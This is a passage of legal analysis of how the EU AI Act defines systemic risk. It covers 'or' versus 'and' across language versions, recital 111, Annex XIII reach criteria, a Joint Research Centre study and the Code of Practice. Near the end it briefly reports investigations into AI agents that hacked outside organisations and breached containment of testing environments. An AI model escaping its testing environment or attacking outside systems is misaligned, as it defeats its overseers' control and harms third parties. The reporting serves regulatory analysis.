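If the AI Office wrote to a provider that it could leave a particular risk out of its assessment, that assurance would help the provider more than any argument about grammar, because it would be closer to the Commission's approval in *On Air Media*. The Commission's general questions and answers are a poor substitute because they summarise the law for everyone and do not assess any particular provider's model.

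A correction to one language version would probably apply from the start, as it did in Romania. A provider that had relied on the old wording could argue that it should not be held liable for the period before the correction, but it would have to follow the corrected text from then on.

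## Ferriere Nord: one version says "and", the others say "or"

The closest precedent on the word "or" is *Ferriere Nord*, a competition case. The Italian version of the EU's ban on cartels had "and" where every other version had "or", and the Court of Justice followed the others. The judgment supports the view that a case based on reach does not also need harm to one of the five listed interests. But unlike the "or" in the cartel ban, the "or" in Article 3(65) cannot spare the Commission from proving an effect on the market.

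### The steel mesh cartel

The EU treaties prohibit agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that "have as their object or effect" the restriction of competition. This ban is in Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, formerly Article 85(1) of the EEC Treaty. An agreement's object is what it aims to do, and its effect is what it does to the market. If two producers agree on a minimum price and then both ignore it, their agreement has an anti-competitive object but probably no effect.

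Ferriere Nord, an Italian company, made welded steel mesh for reinforcing concrete. In 1989 the Commission fined it and 13 other producers for fixing prices and sharing markets. According to the Court of First Instance's *Ferriere Nord SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), it attended a meeting in Paris in April 1981 where French, Italian and Belgian producers agreed on prices and discounts. They also limited the Italian producers to 32,000 or 33,000 tonnes over twelve months, including 4,000 tonnes for Ferriere Nord. Its fine was 320,000 ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro.

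The company admitted taking part and did not dispute that the agreements aimed to fix prices and quotas. It argued that its participation had made no difference because its factories were in eastern Italy, transport to France was expensive, and it exported much less than its quota allowed. This defence to the charge of restricting competition could work only if the Commission had to prove an effect. The company therefore relied on the Italian text, which had "e" ("and") between "object" and "effect".

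The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected the argument. The conjunction mattered to the outcome because the court found only that the agreements could have had an appreciable effect on competition, not that they did.

### The Court's answer

Ferriere Nord argued on appeal that judges should consult other language versions only when one version is unclear, and that the Italian version was clear. In *Ferriere Nord SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted that the Italian text, on its own, unambiguously required both object and effect. It still rejected the argument, because EU rules must be interpreted uniformly in the light of all the language versions, and all the others expressly made object and effect alternatives.

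The Court's reasoning is very short and does not mention the purpose of the cartel ban, although the Court normally considers purpose when language versions diverge. It may have seen no need to, since it had treated object and effect as alternatives for three decades. *Ferriere Nord* is therefore strong authority against relying on a single version that contradicts all the others, but it offers little guidance when the versions are more evenly divided.

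The Court of First Instance also held in Ferriere Nord that a company can infringe the cartel ban intentionally without knowing that it is breaking the law. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct aimed to restrict competition. Like cartel fines, fines under the AI Act require intent or negligence. If the EU courts took the same approach to the Act, a provider that knowingly left a risk out of its assessment could not defend itself merely by saying that it had misread "or".

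### What follows from "or" in cartel cases

The alternative reading goes back to the European Court of Justice's *Societe Technique Miniere v Maschinenbau Ulm GmbH* (1966), a case about an exclusive dealing agreement. Under that judgment, a court first considers the precise purpose of the agreement in its economic context. If the clauses themselves are not harmful enough, the court looks at the consequences and must find that the agreement has in fact appreciably restricted competition. It compares competition under the agreement with the competition that would have existed without it.

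In *Super Bock Bebidas* (2023), the European Court of Justice explicitly based this order of examination on the word "or". Once an authority has established an anti-competitive object, it does not have to examine the effects. This saves a lot of work, because proving an effect means reconstructing how the market would have developed without the agreement.

The Court has since insisted on care in using this shortcut. Super Bock, a Portuguese drinks company, set minimum resale prices for distributors that supplied hotels, restaurants and cafés. It monitored the distributors, and those that charged less risked losing discounts or supplies. An EU regulation treated minimum resale prices as a "hardcore restriction", which excluded them from an automatic exemption. The European Court of Justice nevertheless held that the Portuguese court could find an anti-competitive object only after establishing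 that the agreement was sufficiently harmful, considering its terms, aims and economic and legal context.

The European Court of Justice's *CD Tondela and Others* (April 2026), a football case, follows the same approach. In April 2020, Portuguese clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended a contract unilaterally because of the pandemic. The Portuguese competition authority found an anti-competitive object, but the national court had doubts because the agreement also helped keep teams together until the season could resume.

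According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that agreements of this kind should in principle count as restrictions by object, but accepted that the pandemic and the aim of preserving the integrity of the competitions were relevant. The Court left the final assessment to the Portuguese court, according to its press release. *CD Tondela (C-133/24)*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt, notes that national courts apparently have to assess the degree of harm thoroughly even when the conduct is manifestly harmful.

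None of these judgments reads "or" as "and". They require the authority to show that the agreement is harmful by its nature, but not that it has already done damage. The reach limb is loosely similar, since it still requires some kind of harm, though not one of the listed harms.

### When purpose changed the conjunction

The European Court of Justice has also read "and" as "or". *DR and TV2 Danmark A/S v NCB* (2012) concerned two Danish broadcasters that commissioned programmes from outside production companies. An EU copyright directive allows member states to let broadcasters make temporary recordings without the author's permission, provided they use their "own facilities". Under a recital, these include the facilities of someone acting for the broadcaster.

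The language versions differed on what "acting for" requires. In 17 of them, including the English, French and Danish, the outside company had to act on behalf of the broadcaster *and* under its responsibility. The Czech, German and Maltese versions had "or". The Court chose "or" despite the clear majority for "and".

The Court reasoned that the legislature wanted a close link between the broadcaster and the outside company, so that the company could not use the exception for its own benefit. A company acting on the broadcaster's behalf has such a link, because everything it does is attributable to the broadcaster. A company acting under the broadcaster's responsibility has more freedom, but the broadcaster must compensate authors for any damage the company causes. Either condition achieves the legislature's purpose by itself, so the Court treated them as alternatives. It added that this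 reading gave broadcasters more freedom to conduct their business without affecting the substance of copyright.

*DR and TV2 Danmark* shows that the Court does not always take a conjunction literally, but it offers limited support to a provider that wants to read "or" as "and" in Article 3(65). The Court relied on the provision's purpose because the language versions conflicted, so any literal reading would have contradicted some of them. Its reading also made the conditions easier to meet, whereas the provider's reading would add a condition.

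The Court has also read "or" as cumulative. In *Commission v France* (Case C-304/02, 2005), France had failed for years to comply with an earlier judgment on fisheries controls. The treaty allowed the Court to impose "a lump sum or penalty payment", and the Court imposed both. It held that "or" could be alternative or cumulative, and that the aim of making member states comply with judgments favoured the cumulative sense.

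However, "cumulative" in that case meant that the Court *could* impose both penalties, not that it always had to. In Article 3(65), this sense of "or" would mean only that a market impact can result from reach and negative effects together, which nobody disputes. A provider needs the stricter sense, in which reach is never enough without a listed harm. No court appears to have read "or" that way.

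### How far the analogy with Article 3(65) goes

The cartel cases show that the Court will let a single word have large consequences. Because of "or", the Commission does not have to prove what is often the hardest part of a cartel case, and the Court did not change this when Ferriere Nord pointed to a clear "and" in its own language. A provider whose language version of the AI Act has "or", as all the versions compared so far do, has a weaker argument than Ferriere Nord had.

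The comparison helps less in working out what the Commission still has to prove, because "or" has a different place in each rule. Under the likelier, narrow reading of "or" in Article 3(65), reach and negative effects are two possible causes of a single market impact. The table compares a cartel case based on object with a systemic-risk case based on reach.

| | Cartel case based on object | Systemic-risk case based on reach |
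|---|---|---|
| What "or" joins | An anti-competitive object and an anti-competitive effect | Two causes of a market impact |
| What the Commission need not prove | An actual effect on competition | Harm to a listed interest |
| What it must still prove about the market | That the agreement is harmful enough by nature and may affect trade between member states | That the risk has a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach |
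| Other conditions | An agreement or similar coordination between companies | A possible harm, specific to high-impact capabilities, that can spread along the value chain |

In a cartel case, the Commission does not have to examine effects on competition once it has shown an anti-competitive object. But if it proved that forty million people in the Union use a frontier model, it would still have to examine the model's impact on the market.

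Another difference is that some agreements, such as those that fix prices, are harmful by nature, which is why the Court accepts the shortcut for cartels. Wide use of a model is not harmful by nature, so reach alone gives a court no comparable reason to presume harm.

The cartel rule's separate condition about trade between member states is a better guide to the impact condition. Ferriere Nord also argued that its agreements had not actually affected trade, and the European Court of Justice replied that they only had to be capable of affecting it. The influence on trade must be foreseeable with sufficient probability from objective facts, but it can be indirect or potential. A court could treat the market impact of a systemic risk similarly, since a risk also concerns something that has not yet happened. The comparison is reasonable, but the case is not a precedent, because Article 3(65)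 has "having a significant impact" where the cartel ban has "may affect".

The Court's caution about restrictions by object might also apply here. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Court interprets "object" strictly and reserves it for coordination so harmful that there is no need to assess its effects. A provider could argue that the reach limb should be read just as strictly, because it lets the Commission classify a risk as systemic without a listed harm. A court might then require more than user statistics, as the specificity condition already does. This would affect how much evidence the Commission needs, but reach and harm would still be alternatives.

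### If another language version has "and"

If just one of the sixteen language versions not yet compared had "and" between reach and the negative effects, "or" would almost certainly prevail under *Ferriere Nord*.

If several language versions had "and", *DR and TV2 Danmark* would be the better precedent, and a court would ask whether each cause alone can serve the definition's purpose. Negative effects clearly can, since the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Reach can too if the purpose includes protecting the internal market from large disruptions, as the impact condition suggests. A provider could reply that the Act is mainly meant to protect people rather than prevent lost sales, and that in the Danish case the Court favoured the reading that left businesses more freedom. That consideration would favour "and" in Article 3(65).

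But the Court mentioned business freedom only as additional support, after it had already decided the case based on legislative purpose. Requiring both causes would bring back the January 2024 draft's gap for dangerous models with few users. That would undermine the Act's protective aim much more than the extra burden would restrict providers' freedom, so "or" would probably prevail even then.

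## Recital 111 and Annex XIII: designating a model because of its reach

A model far behind the frontier probably cannot become a model with systemic risk just because many businesses use it. The best counterarguments are that recital 111 treats market reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and that Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model for having an equivalent "impact". But a recital cannot override an article, and the Commission designates models "as presenting systemic risks", which Article 3(65) ties to high-impact capabilities.

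The "or" in Article 3(65) only joins two causes of a market impact, but the "or" in recital 111 would allow a model into the systemic-risk category even if it lacked the capabilities on which the definition depends.

### The wording of recital 111 and Article 51(1)(b)

*Recital 111*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The same sentence starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so reach without such capabilities should not be enough. Read without that premise, the clause about reach would cover even an old, cheap model used in every office.

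The contradiction probably arose because nobody updated the sentence in Recital 111 after the negotiators dropped the separate route for market reach in December 2023. The recital still describes that route. It also uses "internal market" and "its reach", where the final definition uses "Union market" and "their reach". This makes the sentence weaker evidence of what the legislature wanted, although the Parliament and the Council did adopt it with the rest of the Act.

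Article 51(1)(b) has a similar problem. In the European Commission's copy of the article, a model qualifies if the Commission decides it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) sets out only high-impact capabilities, so there is no impact to compare the model's impact with. The phrase made sense only while the draft had the separate route for market impact.

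The European Commission's official copy of *Recital 111* instead uses a comparison with capabilities or an impact "captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold. The Commission would then ask whether a model affects the Union about as much as models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations do. This comparison is still hard to apply, because one model above the threshold may have a few hundred customers and another hundreds of millions.

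### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. The first five describe the model itself:

- the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools

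The last two criteria concern reach. Point (f) is whether the model has a "high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which is presumed once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold or location specified.

The presumption in point (f) resembles the one for training compute but has a much weaker effect. The compute presumption is enough for classification under Article 51(1)(a) unless the provider can show otherwise. A model with 10,000 business users is presumed only to meet one of the seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate it.

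The number of registered business users is also a crude measure. A model would satisfy point (f) if 10,000 bakeries signed up for a free trial, but not if only 200 banks relied on it every day. The Act does not explain how a provider can rebut the presumption, but evidence that most registered firms never use the model should help. An external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) examines reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

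The Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms, also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users. Under that Act, meeting the threshold counts towards a presumption only if the company also has 45 million monthly end-users and meets a test of financial size. The comparison suggests that 10,000 business users is a low threshold, and a poor reason to impose the AI Act's heaviest duties without further evidence.

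Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria. Carey points out that it is unclear whether the Commission must apply every criterion or may select some, and how it should balance them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so designation probably can't follow automatically from one number.

In its questions and answers on AI agents, the European Commission explains that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Autonomy and tool use are aspects of what a model can do, so they fit a definition based on capabilities. That argument is much weaker for user numbers, so the Commission's statement gives less support for treating reach as decisive.

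The Commission also could not easily solve the problem by rewriting the annex. Under Article 52(4), in the European Commission's copy, it may adopt delegated acts "specifying and updating" the criteria, so it could raise the figure of 10,000 or add one for end-users. But it could not make reach alone sufficient for designation, because the annex only helps to apply Article 51(1)(b).

Recital 111 also suggests that thresholds for high-impact capabilities could take account of how many users a model may affect. However, Article 51(3) allows changes to the thresholds only so that they reflect the state of the art. Its examples are better algorithms and more efficient hardware, neither of which has much to do with a model's popularity. As Carey notes, a delegated act also cannot change an essential element of a law, and the link between systemic risk and capabilities is probably such an element.

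### What a recital can do against an article

Under the Court of Justice's settled case law on recitals, the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions (*Nilsson*, Case C-162/97, 1998). *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (Case C-136/04, 2005) added that a recital cannot be used to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

In *Casa Fleischhandels* (Case 215/88, 1989), the Court accepted that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. The EU institutions' Joint Practical Guide likewise tells drafters to put reasons in the recitals and keep rules out of them.

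Under these judgments, the effect of recital 111 depends on the provision it is used to interpret. Article 51(1)(a) mentions only high-impact capabilities. If recital 111 could add "or significant impact ... due to its reach" to that provision, popular models would enter the systemic-risk category automatically, without a Commission decision. That would be a new rule, so the recital cannot have this effect.

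Article 51(1)(b) is different because "an impact" is unclear, so the recital can legitimately help interpret it. The recital supports reading the phrase as an impact on the internal market that comes from wide use, and so does Annex XIII(f). A provider would find it difficult to argue that reach is irrelevant to designation.

The recital cannot remove the specificity condition from Article 3(65). Lawyers can disagree about how strictly to read "specific to the high-impact capabilities", but a risk unrelated to such capabilities is clearly outside those words.

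The rule on recitals does not end the dispute, because the words "or an impact" are in an article, and an annex is as binding as the articles. Even without recital 111, a court would have to reconcile two binding provisions. One seems to allow reach instead of capabilities, while the other requires every systemic risk to be linked to capabilities.

### Ways to reconcile Article 51(1)(b) with the definition

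The simplest solution is to treat reach as supporting evidence. The Commission would have to show that a model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and user numbers would help only in doubtful cases. Recital 110, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, supports this because it describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities *and* reach. Carey's account of the annex is close to this reading because it lists user numbers among the ways to establish high-impact capabilities.

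This reading would give "or an impact" no effect. Article 51(1)(b) would also add little to Article 51(1)(a), which already covers a model that matches the best models on benchmarks, whatever its training compute. Article 51(1)(b) would mainly be useful for specialised models, such as one that equals the state of the art only for biological sequences, a type of data that Annex XIII(d) mentions. Popularity is also poor evidence of capability, because people choose models for their price too, or because the models come with other software.

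Another solution is to separate a model's status from the definition of systemic risk. Article 51 would determine which providers have extra duties, and Article 3(65) would only describe the risks they must look for. A popular but mediocre model could then be classified as a model with systemic risk. This gives full effect to "or an impact" and to recital 111, and it fits the structure of Article 51, which does not mention the definition.

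But Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", and Article 3(65) defines that term. When a provider requests a reassessment under Article 52(5), the question is likewise whether the model still presents systemic risks. The separation would also leave the provider's main duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without any content, because its model could not present such risks. Its other duties under Article 55 would still have some use, especially if thousands of firms depended on the model.

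Hacker and colleagues want the legislature to make this separation. They propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and set out separately which providers have duties under Article 55, for example by training compute, benchmark results or company size. The proposal is sensible, but they present it as a reform because they read the current law as requiring high-impact capabilities for classification. On their reading, even the broader criteria in Annex XIII remain tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models.

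A court could instead loosen the specificity condition by adopting the test by presence, under which weaker models may share the capability behind a risk. A less capable model could then present systemic risks, and the provisions would no longer conflict, but the definition would exclude very little. Hacker and colleagues reject that test, partly because the AI Office assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models and do not include generic text or image generation.

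The most convincing solution applies both tests, one to the model and one to the risk. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission could rely on reach to show an equivalent impact, without proving that the model as a whole matches the most advanced models. But it would also have to identify at least one risk that meets Article 3(65), including the specificity condition. Suppose a mid-range model is as good as the best at writing software but mediocre at everything else, and thousands of companies have built it into their systems. Its reach could justify a designation, because a flaw in its programming work would be both widespread and tied to a frontier-level capability.

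This reading also has drawbacks. It assumes that a model can have one high-impact capability under Article 3(65) without having "high impact capabilities" as a whole under Article 51(1)(a), a distinction the Act does not explicitly make. It also gives recital 111 less effect than its wording suggests, because a popular model that lags behind in every capability stays outside the category.

Some scholars would regard that last result as a mistake. Hacker and colleagues worry that the Act may miss smaller systems deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, and Carey makes the same criticism of the compute threshold. They may well be right about the policy, but the legislature wrote "specific to the high-impact capabilities" into the definition, and a court cannot ignore those words just because a different rule would work better.

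A court might still separate a model's status from its risk. The legislature put "or an impact" in a binding provision and attached a precise number of business users to it, which would be unusual if impact could never replace capabilities. This is a serious argument for the Commission, but the reference to "presenting systemic risks" in Article 52(4) makes it less likely to succeed, because the Commission would have to explain why the full definition of "systemic risk" does not apply there.

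### Three models compared

The table shows three invented general-purpose models, which differ in training compute and in how many people or businesses use them. The last two rows follow the reading that applies both tests.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | Above 10^25 | 3 × 10^24, well behind the frontier | Above 10^25 |
| Users in the Union | 200 businesses | 14,000 registered businesses | 60 million end-users |
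| Article 51(1)(a) | Presumed to qualify | Does not qualify | Presumed to qualify |
| Article 51(1)(b) | Not needed | Reach meets the presumption in Annex XIII(f) | Not needed |
| Article 3(65) | Most likely through negative effects | Specificity condition probably not met | Either limb, depending on the possible harm |
| Likely result | In the category | Outside the category | In the category |

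**Model A** can enter the category with hardly any reach because its training compute triggers the presumption. The provider may argue under Article 52(2) that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. A small customer base is a weak argument, since it is a fact about sales rather than the model and can change within weeks. The 200 customers may also include banks or software companies that serve millions of people.

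Under Article 3(65), the reach limb is of little use against Model A unless those customers spread its effects widely. The negative-effects limb is more promising because it does not depend on user numbers.

**Model B** is the test of whether reach can replace capabilities. It has 4,000 more business users than point (f) requires, but it used less than a third of the compute that triggers the other presumption. Its capabilities also do not match those of the most advanced models. The first five criteria in Annex XIII would mostly count against designation.

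The Commission would also have difficulty identifying a systemic risk. An outage could be expensive for 14,000 companies, but many other models can do the same work, so the loss has little to do with high-impact capabilities. That would change if testing showed that Model B matched the frontier in one important respect. Otherwise, the Commission could succeed only by treating the model's status as separate from the definition of systemic risk, or by loosening the specificity condition.

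If the Commission designated Model B anyway, its provider would normally have two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision. The reassessment procedure under Article 52(5) would be a poor substitute because it requires new reasons, and an argument that the Commission misread Article 51(1)(b) from the start would not be new.

**Model C** is in the category because of its training compute, so its classification does not depend on its 60 million users. The lack of documented harm does not remove it from the category, because a risk requires only a possible harm. Under Article 52(3), the provider has to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risks.

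For both Model A and Model C, the provider's best argument would be that frontier models have become more capable since the legislature set the compute threshold. Recital 111 describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities. If the provider proved that the model's risks were no greater than those of ordinary models, the specificity condition would not be met. Model C would then be in much the same position as Model B, and its 60 million users should not keep it in the category.

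If Model C is still near the frontier, its reach instead affects which risks the provider has to assess. Under the reading that reach can cover commercial harms outside the five listed interests, the provider would have to include the cost of an outage or withdrawal to companies that no weaker model could serve.

### Designations and disputes up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Article 51(1)(b), for reach or any other reason, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. There are no known contested classifications or court actions under Articles 51 and 52.

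A dispute could exist without the public knowing, because providers send their notifications and counterarguments to the Commission and Article 52 does not require anyone to publish them. The system also depends heavily on what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about compute use. Without such checks, the Commission might not learn that a provider had wrongly left its model out of the category.

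The AI Office already treats some models as having systemic risk. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. These models probably entered the category through the compute threshold, because that route needs no Commission decision.

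The first disputes about enforcement concern safety incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The legal question is whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and the companies' user numbers are not obviously relevant to it.

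The scientific panel, whose qualified alerts can lead to a designation, has been working on the same incidents. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment. At the second meeting, on 23 November, they discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions neither a qualified alert nor market reach.

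*ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Under that law, unlike the AI Act, user numbers alone can bring a platform or search engine under the strictest rules. The decision concerns ChatGPT as a service, and it is not evidence that the Commission would designate the model behind a service under the AI Act because of its reach.

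## Reach in the Joint Research Centre study and the Code of Practice

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, four researchers make the most detailed proposal for using reach. They suggest that reach could count towards systemic risk once millions of people use a model, even if the model is not at the frontier. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines, both from July 2025, give reach a much smaller role and tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. None of the three documents binds a court. The guidelines would probably matter most in a dispute, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

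### How small biases could add up

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines risks that exist only because a particular model has many users. The study came from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre ran with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The editors present its analysis and recommendations as the authors' opinion, not the Commission's position.

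The study's threat model, its account of how harm would come about, begins with chat assistants that influence what information people see and how they see it. Repeated slanted answers may gradually change what a user believes, and if millions of people use the same model, these small changes can add up to an effect on society. For example, suppose a slant in a model's answers changed the opinion of one user in a thousand about a proposed law. Ten people would change their minds if the model had 10,000 users, but 40,000 would if it had 40 million, which could be enough to decide a close referendum.

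In Röttger and colleagues' examples, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever somebody asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in its stories, or spread misconceptions about climate change. It might also treat American customs as the norm, which could make societies more alike and give some groups worse service. None of this requires a frontier model, because any reasonably capable language model can be biased.

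They concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so these risks are probably less severe than, say, help with building a biological weapon. But they consider these risks much more likely, and think the harm is almost certainly happening already because people use the models so widely. Since risk depends on probability as well as severity, a mild harm that is nearly certain can still be a considerable risk. The harm also arises from ordinary use rather than misuse, so a provider that only tests whether its model can help attackers would not find it.

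The mechanism is plausible, but the study contains no measurements of how much a biased model changes its users' beliefs. Its references are legal texts, an earlier Commission report, a draft of the Code and companies' technical documentation. The Commission would need better evidence to show that a particular model presents such a risk.

### Which parts of Article 3(65) the study addresses

Röttger and colleagues quote Article 3(65), recitals 110 and 111, and Annex XIII, and conclude that the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but they do not discuss the specificity condition, although it is in the definition they quote. This is a serious gap because their main claim is that the risks do not depend on frontier capabilities.

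Bias fails the test by category because weaker models are biased too. It passes the test by degree only if there is evidence that the most advanced models make it significantly worse. Greater trust in such models might be evidence of this for a frontier model, but not for the older, widely used models that make the study's proposal distinctive. Bias in those older models passes only the loose test by presence.

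The impact condition is also a difficulty, because a model that sways voters affects society but does not obviously affect prices, sales or competition. The example of worse service for some groups is closer to a market impact in the economic sense, since those customers get less for their money.

The study also does not test whether reach can replace a listed harm. All its examples involve fundamental rights or society as a whole, so they already fit the negative-effects limb, and reach only makes the harm larger. Röttger and colleagues exclude the disruption of labour markets because it comes from AI in general rather than from one model. They also exclude the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare and finance, which they regard as a different conception of reach. Lost sales during an outage do not appear. The study therefore supports the idea that reach can matter without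 frontier capabilities, but offers almost no guidance on purely commercial losses.

### Counting the people who use a model

The study defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, whether by typing questions into a chatbot or by sending requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets software call the model. People who use a product built on the model also count, so a chatbot's users are users of the model behind it.

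Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote, seeing a recommendation that a model selected, or receiving an automated decision. They do so because almost every internet user would otherwise be within reach of the major models, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

This makes the measure workable, but it misses some of what Article 3(65) covers. Suppose 200 banks use a model to decide on loans for 30 million customers. Only some bank employees interact with the model directly, so its reach under the study's definition is a few thousand people. Yet an error in the model could affect all 30 million customers through the value chain. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a risk cannot spread.

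The companies that offer access to a model would report three figures for it each month:

- registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through a website or app
- for services without registration, the number of internet addresses that sent more than that number
- users who made more than that number of requests through an API

The minimum number of requests should be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. API figures can be far too low, because a single API customer may run an app with a million users. The study therefore has the company behind the app report its own users. Some people would then be counted twice, for example by using the same model through two services, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

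The Joint Research Centre study rejects easier sources of data. Downloads, search traffic and news coverage show that a model is popular, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT, but not which version of which model answers them. The legal duties attach to the model, so the regulator needs figures that only the companies have.

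The proposal may require more than the Act allows. The study uses "provider" for any company that makes a model available for people to use, including one that hosts somebody else's model. Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, so a hosting company may not be a provider under the Act. Röttger and colleagues expressly leave open whether the Act covers the monthly reports.

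### Thousands of users to report, millions to matter

The study has two thresholds, and the lower one determines which companies must report. It would probably be thousands of users across all the general-purpose models a company offers, and would cover hundreds of companies. The regulator could adjust it to capture, say, 90 percent of all use or the 100 largest companies.

The higher threshold applies to a model's total users across all the companies that offer it. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might be relevant to systemic risk only when it affects millions of people. They expect a few models to have many millions of users and many others to have few, so a threshold at this level would cover only the most popular models.

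Both figures are estimates. There is little public information on how many people use each model, and even less on users in the EU, so the study recommends collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds. Both figures still differ sharply from the 10,000 registered business users at which the Act's presumption applies, though that presumption counts businesses rather than people.

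A threshold based on monthly use also fits poorly with the Act's procedure for reassessment. According to the study, regulators would reassess models regularly, perhaps every month, as the models gain and lose users. But under the Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months. If a model passed the threshold during a brief surge in popularity and then lost most of its users, its provider could remain subject to the extra duties long after use had fallen below the threshold.

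### How far the study recommends using reach

The study's abstract proposes using reach "where appropriate, as one criterion amongst others". The abstract in the Joint Research Centre's online record, which lists the editors Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) as authors, omits both qualifications and calls reach "a criterion". Parts of the study also refer to a "reach trigger" for systemic-risk status. A reader could easily conclude that the experts want user numbers to be decisive.

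The cautious version represents their position better. They warn that a criterion based on reach alone would extend the duties to more companies and could distract from the dangers of frontier capabilities. Rules about bias may also be politically contentious, and the regulator would need people who understand social effects as well as technical safety. Röttger and colleagues do not weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

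The Joint Research Centre study considers whether the extra duties would help against the risks it describes. Protecting a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, against theft does nothing about bias. But a provider's general duty to assess and document risks could include tests for bias, so the study concludes that the duties are compatible with risks from reach. It cites the third draft of the Code for this because the final version had not yet been published.

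### Essential and contributing characteristics in the Code

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) separates the characteristics that make a risk systemic from those that merely contribute. Appendix 1 lists three essential characteristics: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

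The Code lists "reach-dependent" as one of six contributing characteristics and explains that "the risk increases with model reach". The others include how fast a risk can materialise and whether the damage is reversible. A risk can therefore be systemic under the Code even if few people use the model. Having millions of users does not make a risk systemic if it lacks an essential characteristic.

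The Code changes the role of reach. In Article 3(65), reach is one of two possible causes of the market impact. The Code keeps the market impact in its list of essential characteristics but leaves out both causes. The negative effects appear elsewhere in Appendix 1, where the five listed interests become the five types of risk that companies must consider. Reach appears only as a factor that increases risk, as in recital 110.

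The difference affects how commercial losses are treated. A company that has signed the Code first lists possible risks under the five types and then checks their characteristics. A sudden price rise that hurts thousands of firms, but threatens neither economic security nor society as a whole, belongs to none of the types, so the company would probably never consider whether it has a significant market impact.

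That makes the Code's procedure narrower than the reading under which reach can cover harms outside the list, but it is not a strong argument against that reading. When in doubt, signatories must interpret Appendix 1 in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. Under the glossary, the Act's definitions also prevail over any competing interpretation of the same terms in the Code. A provider could not use the five types to exclude a risk that Article 3(65) includes.

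Reach still has practical effects under the Code. Appendix 1 treats the number of business users and end-users, including people who use a product built on the model, as a possible source of systemic risk. The assessment must cover widely used versions of the model, not just the most advanced ones. Signatories also accept that they should project current adoption rates forward when identifying risks, so a company cannot ignore a fast-growing model just because it still has few users.

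The Code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Harmful manipulation is closest to the concern in the Joint Research Centre study, because the Code's description of it mentions large populations. But the Code describes it as a "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, whereas a biased model may mislead people without anyone intending it. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" separately, among tendencies that could be sources of risk. It therefore allows companies to treat the study's examples as systemic, but doesn't require every company to do so.

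In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups describe specificity to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. They drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They also asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce those rules only for risks specific to the frontier. A separate route for popular but less capable models would contradict that approach.

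### Capabilities in the Commission's guidelines

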